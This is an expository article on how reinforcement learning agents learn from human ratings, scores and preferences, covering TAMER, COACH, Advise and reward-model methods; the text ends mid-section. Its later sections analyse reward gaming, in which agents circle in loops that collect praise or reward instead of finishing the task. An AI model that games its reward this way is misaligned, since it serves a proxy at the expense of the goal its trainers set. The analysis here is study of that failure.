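# Coarse Ratings and Numerical Scores as Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning

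## What the human judges and on what scale

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, which moves it to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Normally a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number for each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward over time.

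Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal built Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which a simulated robot cook called Sophie learns to bake a cake, to study how people teach a learning agent (*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, 2006). The game has about 10,000 states, each recording where Sophie, the flour, eggs, spoon, bowl and tray are, and what the bowl and tray contain. In each state Sophie has between two and seven possible actions, such as picking up the flour or moving towards the oven. The game gives a reward of −1 for certain disasters, such as putting the eggs in the oven. For guidance along the way, Sophie depended on 18 participants, who dragged a bar up or down with the mouse to send a reward anywhere between −1 and 1.

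People judge the agent's behavior because reward functions are hard to write. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that an expert has to understand how actions affect the goal, and may spend a long time adjusting the reward values to keep the agent from scoring well in unintended ways. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that must learn where its new owners like things put away. No programmer could specify these preferences in advance for every home, but the owners can watch the robot and judge how it did.

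Researchers call such a judgement evaluative feedback, to distinguish it from a demonstration, which shows the agent what to do, and an instruction, which tells it what to do. People can often judge behaviour that they could not perform. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the trainer to a sports coach, whose comments help an athlete even though the coach cannot play at the athlete's level.

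### Trajectories, returns and reward models

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the agent, and a segment is a short stretch of it. The return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards usually counting for less. Over $k$ steps, with reward $r_t$ at step $t$,

$$R = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \gamma^{t-1} r_t .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the agent values later reward. Thomaz and colleagues used 0.75 for Sophie. Suppose three actions in a row, ending with stirring the batter, earn 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The return is 0.2 + (0.75 × 0.4) + (0.75² × 0.8) = 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.95. With $\gamma$ = 1, every reward would count in full and the return would be 1.4. With $\gamma$ = 0, the agent would be myopic, meaning that it would count only the first reward, 0.2, and would prefer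 any action that earned 0.3 immediately, even if no reward followed.

When there is no reward function, researchers can fit a reward model, usually a neural network, to the human judgements so that it predicts a reward for any action in any state. The agent then trains on these predictions, including in states that no person has judged. Some methods instead use the feedback to change the policy directly.

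The longer the segment a person judges, the more the reward model has to infer about the reward for each step. If someone rates a segment of three cooking steps "good", the rating applies to their total reward. Rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 add up to 1.4, but so do 1.4, 0 and 0. Only ratings of other segments that share some of these steps can distinguish the two.

### Two independent choices

Whoever collects the feedback has to decide what the person judges and how the person expresses the judgement, and researchers have tried nearly every combination. The taxonomy by Metz and colleagues, based on a survey of 141 papers, treats these as separate dimensions. Its "temporal granularity" ranges from a single state or action through segments to whole episodes and beyond, and its "choice set size" ranges from two options through whole-number scales to a continuum.

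The simplest way to give feedback on single actions is with two buttons, "+" and "−". *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes the popularity of this binary critique to its ease for non-experts. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, describe trainers who give only positive and negative signals in TAMER, an early framework for training agents by hand. Binary feedback is close to a three-level scale, however, and Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, list TAMER's values as −1, 0 and 1, with 0 for a neutral response.

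In a case study from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), a trainer taught a small wheeled robot with the COACH algorithm by pressing buttons on a game controller to send −1, +1 or +4. The robot acted every 33 milliseconds, much faster than anyone can react, so the software credited each signal to what the robot had done about 0.2 seconds earlier and, to a lesser degree, to the actions before that. When actions are this fast, treating a signal as a rating of a single action is partly a convention. For language models, the counterpart of an action can be one step of written reasoning. The labellers for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) marked each step of a solution positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be correct and reasonable, and a positive one also had to make progress towards the answer.

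Finer scales for single actions exist too. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, showed two groups of 45 online workers three-second clips, each of one action by a robot arm. One group rated the actions "good" or "bad" and the other rated them from 0 to 10. In *GUIDE*, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), the trainer hovers the mouse over a window instead of pressing buttons, and the mouse's position gives a continuous score at every step. They argue that finding the right button distracts the trainer and that a three-value scale can't record the ratings in between. A finer scale need not take longer to use. In the study by Yu and colleagues, workers needed about half an hour on average with either scale, and the averages differed by only 34 seconds.

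White and colleagues have the person assign each segment to one of several labelled classes. The scale can have as few as two classes ("bad" and "good"), and a five-class scale might run from "very bad" to "very good". In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) used program-generated ratings from 1 to 10 for segments of up to 50 steps. Ji and Chen reuse the GUIDE recordings, which pair each continuous score with a clip of three consecutive frames. The trainers watched the agent without a break, so the clips reflect how the researchers stored the data more than what the trainers set out to judge.

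*Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) has a teacher score full trajectories from 0 to 10, and cites an earlier method that learned from success-or-failure labels. R4, the method in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), learns from ordered classes of trajectories, but its online experiments used sampled segments and simulated ratings. There is no clear example of a person rating one whole trajectory on a continuous slider. The nearest is *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), where a person uses the slider to show how much they prefer one trajectory to another.

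| Unit judged | Binary | A few ordered levels | Fine number | Continuous slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | TAMER: positive or negative | COACH: −1, +1 or +4 | Yu and colleagues: 0 to 10 | GUIDE: mouse position, −1 to 1 |
| Segment | White and colleagues: two classes | White and colleagues: three or more classes | Metz and colleagues: 1 to 10, simulated | Ji and Chen: GUIDE scores on three-frame clips |
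| Whole trajectory | Success or failure (method cited by Liu and colleagues) | R4: ordered classes | Liu and colleagues: 0 to 10 | No clear example |

A fair comparison varies only the scale (within one row of the table) or only the unit (within one column). The study by Yu and colleagues meets this standard because both groups watched the same clips, but many comparisons do not. The method of Liu and colleagues needed less feedback than PEBBLE, but it used scores on full trajectories while PEBBLE uses preferences between partial ones, so the saving cannot be credited to scores alone. GUIDE's best-known result, a gain of up to 30% in success rate, does not show how sliders compare with other forms of feedback, because the baseline agent learned with no human feedback.

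### Ordinal and interval data

Numbers on an ordinal scale show only order, so 5 is better than 4, and 4 is better than 3. On an interval scale, the gaps are also equal, so going from 1 to 2 is the same improvement as going from 4 to 5. People do not necessarily treat evenly spaced numbers as equal steps. Yu and colleagues warn that on a ten-point scale, a person may perceive the distance from 5 to 7 as different from the distance from 3 to 5.

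The spacing between rating levels matters once someone adds or averages the ratings. Suppose behaviour A receives a 3 and a 3, while behaviour B receives a 1 and a 5, so both average 3. If the raters keep 5 for something exceptional, the real qualities behind the five levels might be 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. Then A averages 2 and B averages 5, even though the order of the levels is the same.

Whether ratings serve as ordinal or interval data depends largely on how the learning method uses them. COACH treats its three coarse levels as quantities. It multiplies its policy update by the trainer's signal, so a +4 moves the policy four times as far as a +1, other things being equal. Liu and colleagues collect finer scores, from 0 to 10, but use them mostly as ordinal data. The scores determine which of two trajectories is better, and the size of the gap affects only the confidence assigned to the resulting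 label.

The gaps between adjacent ratings may well be unequal for human raters. Experiments with simulated raters tend to hide this problem because they make the gaps equal by construction. Metz and colleagues produce ratings from 1 to 10 by dividing the range of returns into ten bins of equal width. White and colleagues space their synthetic classes evenly in reward, and Liu and colleagues use a scripted teacher that maps returns linearly onto the score range.

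### Reliability and calibration

Reliability is how closely repeated judgements of the same item agree, whether they come from one person or several. Calibration is how consistently a given rating stands for the same quality across raters, times and contexts.

Ratings can be reliable and still badly calibrated. For example, Ana and Ben might each rate a cleaning robot out of 10. When they rate the same averagely clean room twice, a week apart, Ana gives it 8 both times and Ben gives it 5. Both are consistent, but Ana's 8 and Ben's 5 stand for the same result. If they rate different runs and a researcher pools the scores, the reward model will assign higher rewards to whatever the robot happened to do in the runs Ana rated.

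One person's standard can also change. Ji and Chen suggest that in a search task, an evaluator may reward exploring at first and penalise it later, once the evaluator expects the agent to head for the goal. This drift damages calibration over time, and also lowers reliability if the repeated judgements are spaced far enough apart.

### Pairwise preference

The usual rival to both kinds of rating is the pairwise preference, in which a person looks at two behaviours and states which is better. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes it as the most common type of feedback in that field. In an influential version from 2017, which the survey by Zhang and colleagues describes, Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long. They then fitted a reward model on the assumption that the chance of preferring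 one segment depends on the predicted rewards summed over each:

$$P(\text{1 preferred to 2}) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}} .$$

Here $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the two undiscounted sums. The probability is about 0.73 whether they are 2 and 1 or 12 and 11, because it depends only on their difference. Preferences therefore do not determine the overall level of quality. White and colleagues note that someone who sees two poor runs can pick the better one but cannot say that both are bad. A single answer also does not show how much better the preferred run was.

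One advantage of comparing is that Ana and Ben may well agree on which of two rooms is cleaner, even if their scores are far apart. Human scores can be poorly calibrated and are more prone to inconsistency between annotators, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Many researchers also choose preferences because they expect people to find comparing easier than scoring, though Metz and colleagues present this as an assumption. However, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* notes that each comparison requires the person to assess two trajectories, so the same number of answers means twice as much to watch. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) also treats ratings as potentially cheaper and easier to give than comparisons, and combines the two.

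Humans can state preferences between single actions or between whole trajectories. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) treats these two cases separately. Humans can also express a preference on a scale, as with the slider in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*. Users found a binary choice slightly easier than the slider, but the robot learned significantly better from the slider.

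Ratings and preferences can also fill each other's gaps. *MAVRL* (2026) compares reward models learned from several kinds of feedback in a grid world, a toy environment made of squares. From ratings, the model reliably learned which square was the goal but little about the squares around it. Preferences covered more of the grid, but sometimes led the model to assign high reward to squares the agent often passed through on its way elsewhere. A model trained on both, along with demonstrations and stop signals, closely reconstructed the true reward.

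## How agents learn from feedback on single actions

In TAMER, the agent learns to predict how positively or negatively the trainer would respond to each action, and takes the action with the most positive prediction. The first version, described in *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), played Tetris. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) extended it to tasks in which actions follow each other too quickly for the trainer to judge each one separately.

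### From key press to action

At every time step, the program checks whether the trainer has pressed the positive or the negative key. If the trainer has pressed neither, the program leaves its predictions unchanged, because the trainer may have looked away or finished training.

After a press, the program has to decide which action the trainer meant. In Tetris this is easy, since an action is the final placement of a piece and the agent makes less than one a second. The other test was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to go back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to reach the top. There the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assume that nobody can respond in under 0.2 seconds. The program therefore divides the credit for each press among recent actions. An action that began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before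 it receives the share

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx ,$$

where $f$ is the probability density of the trainer's delay. The shares add up to 1. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. Suppose the trainer presses the positive key just as an action ends. That action is too recent and gets no credit. The one before it took place between 0.15 and 0.3 seconds ago, so 0.1 seconds of it fall inside the 0.4-second window, and it gets 25%. The two actions before that get 37.5% each.

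Next, the program updates a regression model $\hat H(s,a)$, which predicts the trainer's signal for action $a$ in state $s$. It compares the actual signal $h$ with the prediction for the credited actions:

$$\text{error} = h - \sum_i c_i \hat H(s_i, a_i) .$$

If the model predicts 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for the three credited actions, the combined prediction is (0.25 × 0.2) + (0.375 × 0.4) + (0.375 × 0.6) = 0.425. If the signal is +1, the error is 0.575. The program adjusts the model's weights to reduce this error, which also changes the predictions for similar actions in similar states.

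Finally, the agent takes the action with the highest prediction $\hat H$ in its current state. It usually needs no random exploration, because when the trainer keeps punishing an action, the prediction for that action eventually falls below that of another, which the agent then tries. This approach fails if the trainer does not know about some good actions.

The early results showed fast learning more than high final performance. Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared an average of about 66 lines in their third game. One of the better algorithms that learned without a person cleared 5 lines at that stage and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Others eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but needed thousands of games. In 2018, a successor called Deep TAMER replaced the simple model with a deep neural network. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*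 (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Deep TAMER agent ended up performing the task better than its trainers.

### Why TAMER is myopic

TAMER is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a discount factor of zero. The optimal action-value function $Q^*(s,a)$ gives the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. If $s'$ is the next state and $r$ the reward, then

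$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right] .$$

If the human signal $H$ is the reward and $\gamma = 0$, the second term disappears, leaving $Q^*(s,a) = H(s,a)$, so the optimal action is the one with the highest $H$. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for estimating $Q^*$, moves its estimate a little towards $f + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ after each signal $f$. With $\gamma = 0$ it moves the estimate towards $f$ alone, as a regression on the trainer's signals does.

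Knox and Stone designed the agent to ignore the long-term effects of its actions because they assumed that the trainer already takes those effects into account.

To see what depends on this assumption, suppose a robot stands at a junction. Corridor A earns +0.5 immediately but leads to a dead end, with no further reward. Corridor B earns 0 at first and then +1 twice. The returns are

$$R_A = 0.5, \qquad R_B = 0 + \gamma + \gamma^2 .$$

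B is better whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.37. It is worth 1.31 with $\gamma$ = 0.75 and 2 with $\gamma$ = 1. But if the trainer's signals only repeat the immediate rewards, TAMER learns $\hat H$ = 0.5 for A and $\hat H$ = 0 for B. It then chooses A and enters the dead end every time, and more feedback of the same kind reinforces this mistake.

A trainer who knows about the dead end might press the negative key for A and the positive key for B. The same greedy rule then picks B. In general, choosing the action with the highest $H$ is optimal if, in every state, that action also has the highest $Q^*$. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2022) describes TAMER as equivalent to learning $Q^*$ directly from the trainer's feedback. The values of $H$ need not match those of $Q^*$, though, so two buttons can be enough to teach an optimal policy.

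Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, tested both cases with simulated trainers in a 10-by-10 grid. TAMER learned well when the feedback marked whether each action was correct, and badly when the feedback was the immediate reward. Shah and colleagues also cite behavioural evidence that people do not typically give immediate reward when they teach. This makes the dead-end failure less likely with a well-informed trainer, but not with one who has missed the dead end. Delay can cause the same problem, and Knox and Stone left tasks for future work if their results appear too late for the trainer to judge an action soon after it happens.

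White and colleagues, whose method learns from ratings of segments, remark in their review of related work that methods such as TAMER generally choose actions greedily, which "may not yield an optimal policy in continuous control settings". Their experiments compare ratings with pairwise preferences and do not test this claim.

The remark is plausible, but continuous control is not what makes greedy choice fail. A greedy agent can choose wrongly even at the junction, which has only two actions. It would act optimally in continuous control if $H$ ranked actions as $Q^*$ does, but continuous control makes that condition harder to meet. When a robot adjusts its joints many times a second, a trainer can hardly weigh the long-term effect of each adjustment, and the program has to spread each signal over many adjustments. The agent also has to search an infinite set of actions for the one with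 the highest prediction.

### Feedback that depends on the agent's current policy

Even a far-sighted trainer may not give the same action the same signal every time. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, which introduced COACH, reports an experiment on this with online workers. Each worker trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

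The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. One group of workers first watched two "bad" runs, in which the dog walked straight across the green squares. A second group watched two "alright" runs, in which it avoided the green squares but took a longer route than necessary. A third group watched two "good" runs, in which it took the shortest safe route. All three groups then watched the same "alright" run, and the researchers compared the groups' feedback on its first step.

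| Earlier runs | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (dog now improving) | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright (no change) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (dog now getting worse) | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step tended to earn a reward from workers who had seen the dog do worse, and a punishment from the others. A method that treats feedback as a fixed property of the action cannot account for this. COACH instead treats it as the advantage of the action:

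$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(s,a)\, Q^\pi(s,a) .$$

Here $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the current policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and then following that policy. $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over actions, weighted by $\pi(s,a)$, so the advantage is positive when an action has a higher expected return than this average.

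At the junction, with $\gamma$ = 1, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 2. An agent that chooses them equally often averages 1.25, so A's advantage is −0.75 and B's is +0.75. Once the agent always chooses B, its average is 2 and B's advantage is 0, so the trainer can stop praising it. If we add a corridor C worth 1, choosing C deserves praise (+0.5) while the agent always takes A, and punishment (−1) once the agent always takes B. Animal trainers do the same when they reward a rough attempt at first and later insist on something better.

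The dog experiment supports the general idea better than it supports the exact formula. When the dog repeated its usual "alright" behaviour, the advantage should have been about zero, but workers gave clearly negative feedback. They also punished an unchanged dog at least as much as one that was getting worse. This may be because they compared the dog partly with its previous runs and partly with the best route.

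### How COACH learns

COACH has no reward model. It changes the policy directly, using the trainer's signal $f$ in place of the advantage:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s,a) .$$

The parameters $\theta$ determine the policy, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s,a)$ is the direction of change that makes action $a$ more likely. Positive feedback moves the policy in that direction, negative feedback moves it in the opposite direction, and no feedback leaves it unchanged. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a later version for deep networks that uses signals of −1, 0 and 1, so the feedback gives only the direction of the change.

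Trainers can also reward a series of actions at once. COACH keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions, and each signal affects all of them. A parameter $\lambda$ sets how fast the record fades. Suppose the trainer at the junction signals only the immediate rewards. With $\lambda = 0$, choosing B earns no credit. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the two later rewards give that choice a total credit of 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, more than the 0.5 for A.

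Shah and colleagues point out that, even with the trace, COACH ignores the task's discount factor and behaves as if $\gamma$ = 1 when it receives immediate rewards as feedback. In one of their examples, going left is worth about 14 if later rewards count in full, but only about 4 if they hardly count. Going right is worth about 10 immediately. Left is therefore better only when $\gamma$ is above 0.6, but COACH favours it regardless. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the update at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. They prove that it converges when the feedback consists of immediate rewards, correct-or-incorrect labels or advantages, although in general such methods may settle on a policy that is only locally optimal.

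### Matching the method to the feedback

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* also compares Q-learning, TAMER and COACH on three kinds of simulated feedback. The agent had to cross an 8-by-5 grid and avoid a row of penalty squares along the direct route. Each algorithm ran 99 times with each kind of feedback.

When the feedback consisted only of rewards for reaching the goal and penalties for the bad squares, Q-learning did well and TAMER could fail to learn at all. COACH did poorly with $\lambda$ = 0, but reached reasonable behaviour with $\lambda$ = 0.9. When the feedback also included praise for each action that matched an optimal policy, TAMER did slightly better than COACH, while Q-learning failed because it learned to move in loops that earned praise but delayed reaching the goal. With advantages as feedback, COACH did best, and in 29% of runs TAMER had not learned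 the task after 100 attempts.

Each method did well on the feedback its designers had in mind, which is a reason to find out how trainers give feedback before choosing a method. The TAMER result calls for some caution because the simplified version in this test added each signal to a running total instead of fitting a prediction to it, and a total responds differently when the feedback changes over time.

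The wheeled robot from the same work also shows a problem with fitted predictions. The researchers used TAMER to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were in view, it correctly stayed still. The trainer then gave it a single, weaker reward for staying, and it drove forward. To see why, suppose $\hat H$ was 4 for staying and 3 for driving. A reward of 1 would pull the prediction for staying down, possibly below the 3 for driving. In COACH, by contrast, any positive signal makes the action more likely.

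COACH learned all five behaviours that the researchers tried on the robot, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but not the two that the trainer built up from parts. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used techniques that suit COACH, such as praising a behaviour less as the robot mastered it. The case study therefore shows what COACH can do with a skilled trainer, but not how it would compare with TAMER when ordinary users do the training.

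### Feedback as a noisy label

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, read the signal as a label: the trainer is saying that the action was "right" or "wrong", meaning optimal or not. Their algorithm, Advise, allows for mistakes. It assumes that each label is correct with probability $C$. If $\Delta$ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones for an action in a given state, then the probability that the action is optimal is

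$$P(\text{optimal}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}} .$$

With no labels, the probability is 50%. If $C$ = 0.7, one "right" label raises it to 70%, two to about 84% and three to about 93%. Five "right" and two "wrong" labels also give about 93%, because only the difference between the number of "right" and "wrong" labels matters. If $C$ = 0.5, the labels carry no information, and the probability stays at 50% however many there are. When only one action per state can be optimal, a "right" label for one action also counts against the others.

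Unlike TAMER, Advise combines the feedback with what the agent learns from a reward function. To choose an action, the agent multiplies the probabilities from its own learning by those from the feedback. Suppose its experience at the junction favours A by 60% to 40%, and the trainer has called A "wrong" once and B "right" once. With $C$ = 0.7, the products are 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for A and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for B. The agent rescales these to sum to 1, so it chooses B 61% of the time. Since its own learning takes later rewards into account, it can eventually discover a dead end that the trainer missed.

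Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated trainer in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. When the trainer labeled every action correctly, Advise clearly beat three methods that convert labels into numerical rewards. When the trainer labeled half of the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise still did best in Frogger but did worse than two of the three in Pac-Man. Advise also had the advantage of being given the trainer's true $C$, which nobody knows for a real person.

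In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) repeated the test in Pac-Man with 26 volunteers and $C$ fixed at 0.7. The volunteers watched recorded games that paused after each action, and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. On one of the two boards, agents averaged 354 points without feedback, 372 with a simulated trainer and 413 with the volunteers' labels. The simulated trainer marked every departure from one winning strategy as wrong, while the volunteers accepted other good moves.

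The volunteers stayed silent after about 30% of actions. The researchers told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence as approval, and that group's average on that board fell to 371. The average stayed at 410 for those told that silence meant disapproval. Because everyone judged the same recordings, the experiment could not show whether people would have changed their standards as a live agent improved.

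The table applies the three readings to the junction, assuming $\gamma$ = 1, a far-sighted trainer, and an agent that currently chooses A and B equally often.

| Method | Meaning of the signal | Signal for A | Signal for B | Changes as the agent improves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Long-term value of the action | 0.5 | 2 | No |
| COACH | Advantage over the agent's current average | −0.75 | +0.75 | Yes |
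| Advise | Whether the action is optimal | "Wrong" | "Right" | No |

TAMER, COACH and Advise all lead the agent to B. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the main distinction between TAMER and the other two. TAMER replaces the reward function with predicted human feedback, while COACH and Advise use the feedback to guide the policy.

### Newer ways to judge every step

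Several later methods try to get a judgement of every step without asking for a key press each time. In reward sketching, which Cabi and colleagues introduced in 2020, a person watches a recording of a robot and draws a curve showing how close the robot is to completing its task at each moment. A reward model learns from the curves and assigns rewards to a large collection of other recordings, which the agent uses for training. The height of the curve shows progress so far rather than the quality of the latest action, so a robot that stands still just short of its goal would keep a high score.

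Chisari and colleagues use a switch. Their robot arm starts each attempt with the label "good", which applies to every step until the teacher switches it off. The robot then learns by minimising

$$L = -q \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) ,$$

where $q$ is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one. It imitates its own good steps and ignores the bad ones, while COACH would make the bad ones less likely. The teacher can also take over and correct a movement, and corrected steps receive extra weight. After ten demonstrations, this was enough to train a real robot from camera images in less than an hour. The demonstrations and corrections did part of the work, so the result does not show how far the switch alone would have taken the robot.

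GUIDE, the method with the mouse-position slider, adds the trainer's score to the reward for completing the task. It also trains a reward model on the scores, so that learning can continue after the trainer leaves. Ji and Chen's method, Pref-GUIDE, converts the scores into preferences between clips before training this model. It assumes that a trainer's standard stays roughly constant for five seconds, a period that contains ten scored clips. It compares all 45 pairs of these clips and treats the clip with the higher score in each pair as preferred. Scores that differ by less than 5% of the full range count as a tie. The reward model then learns from these preferences as it would from ordinary pairwise comparisons.

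Ji and Chen tested this on GUIDE's recordings of 50 people in three visual games. Reward models trained on the converted preferences led to better agents than models trained to predict the raw scores, provided the original feedback was good. A second version combined the reward models of many trainers by vote and worked with a wider range of trainers. In the more complex games, it outperformed an expert-written reward function. The first comparison is a fair test of how to use the scores, since both approaches started from the same recordings. The voting version's success may be due as much to pooling many people's judgements as to the conversion.

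## Why rewarding each step can keep an agent from finishing

An agent that values later reward avoids the dead end at the junction because it looks beyond the first step of each corridor. But when the rewards come from a person, looking ahead can keep the agent from finishing the task. The agent seeks the most total praise, so if it can return to an earlier state and receive the same praise again, it may collect more by repeating this loop than by finishing.

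Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the positive circuits problem. A positive circuit is a loop of behaviour that returns the agent to its starting state and earns net positive reward each time. Rewards written by a programmer can create such loops too. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

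### When a loop pays more than the goal

Suppose a robot is one step from its goal. Entering the goal earns +3 and ends the run. The robot can instead follow a three-step loop back to the same place. The trainer likes the first two steps and dislikes the last, so they earn +1, +1 and −1.

Going round once earns $1 + \gamma - \gamma^2$ in discounted reward. The robot is then back where it started, three steps later, with the same choice to make. If it always chooses the loop, the value $L$ of doing so is

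$$L = 1 + \gamma - \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 L, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L = \frac{1 + \gamma - \gamma^2}{1 - \gamma^3} .$$

| Discount factor γ | Value of circling for ever | Value of entering the goal | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Finish |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 3 | Finish |
| 0.8 | 2.38 | 3 | Finish |
| 0.9 | 4.02 | 3 | Circle |
| 0.99 | 34.0 | 3 | Circle |
| 1 | No limit | 3 | Circle |

The two options are worth the same when γ is about 0.855. Above that, the robot never finishes, because it faces the same comparison each time it comes back.

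A larger reward for the goal raises this threshold but does not remove the problem. With γ = 0.99, reaching the goal would have to earn more than 34, and with γ = 1 no finite reward would be enough. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) points out that a time limit does not remove the problem either. With γ = 1 and four steps left, the robot can go round once and then finish, for a total of 1 + 3 = 4. With more time, it would go round more times before finishing.

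The loop in this example earns a net reward of +1 whatever the discount factor γ, but it keeps the agent from finishing only when γ is high. If γ is low enough, a trainer can create a positive circuit like this one without noticing.

### Why human feedback is prone to circuits

People tend to praise more than they punish, which makes it likely that some loop will earn more praise than punishment. In Sophie's Kitchen, 69.8% of participants' rewards were positive on average. Most participants already leaned towards praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Knox and Stone, citing a later article by Thomaz and Breazeal, report that 16 of 18 did so. This early bias counted against Thomaz and colleagues' first explanation, which was that participants were responding to Sophie's progress.

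Thomaz and colleagues suggest two reasons. Participants may have felt Sophie needed encouragement, and several said in interviews that they expected the robot to learn better from positive feedback. Participants may also have given up on punishment because Sophie did not visibly react to it.

Some of the rewards were hints about what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it stood on the shelf, apparently to get Sophie to pick it up. The learning algorithm could not recognise these hints and treated them as ordinary reward. An agent can earn this kind of reward without making progress.

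Knox and Stone found an even stronger bias toward positive reward when they went back to two earlier experiments with TAMER, in which 27 people had taught agents to play Tetris and 19 had taught them Mountain Car. In 45 of the 46 cases, the positive rewards added up to more than the negative ones, and in the remaining case the two were equal. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear 10 lines a game gave more praise than punishment.

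Designers of earlier systems seem to have avoided the problem, without naming it, by discounting future reward heavily. When a programmer writes the reward function, γ is rarely below 0.9. Knox and Stone list systems that learned from human reward with values of 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9, as well as TAMER, which used 0. One system for controlling an artificial limb used 0.99, but it acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of its full value.

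### What happens when the agent plans ahead

To see what a far-sighted agent would do with real human feedback, Knox and Stone froze the reward models from the 19 Mountain Car trainers. They used each model as the reward function for a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm, with 15 discount factors. A run ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet the algorithm did well at its own objective, since for every model the agent collected more predicted human reward per run with γ = 1 than with γ = 0. With γ = 1, agents often drove well at first but got worse as training went on. Knox and Stone watched five of these agents, and all five drove around roughly the same circuit of states until time ran out.

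One weakness of this test is that the trainers had taught myopic agents. If they had seen the car going back and forth for praise, they might have changed their feedback. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which people trained the far-sighted agent live.

Online workers taught a simulated robot frog to find water in a 30-square grid world. The shortest route took 19 moves, and the frog moved every 0.8 seconds. Workers pressed one key to reward it and another to punish it, and could press repeatedly to send a stronger signal. The researchers told them to get the frog to the water as fast as possible but let them choose how to reward it.

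The frog learned with VI-TAMER, an algorithm that combines TAMER's model of the trainer's signals with planning. The program knows where each move leads. Every 20 milliseconds, it goes through all the squares and updates the value of each one:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \left[ \hat H(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \right] .$$

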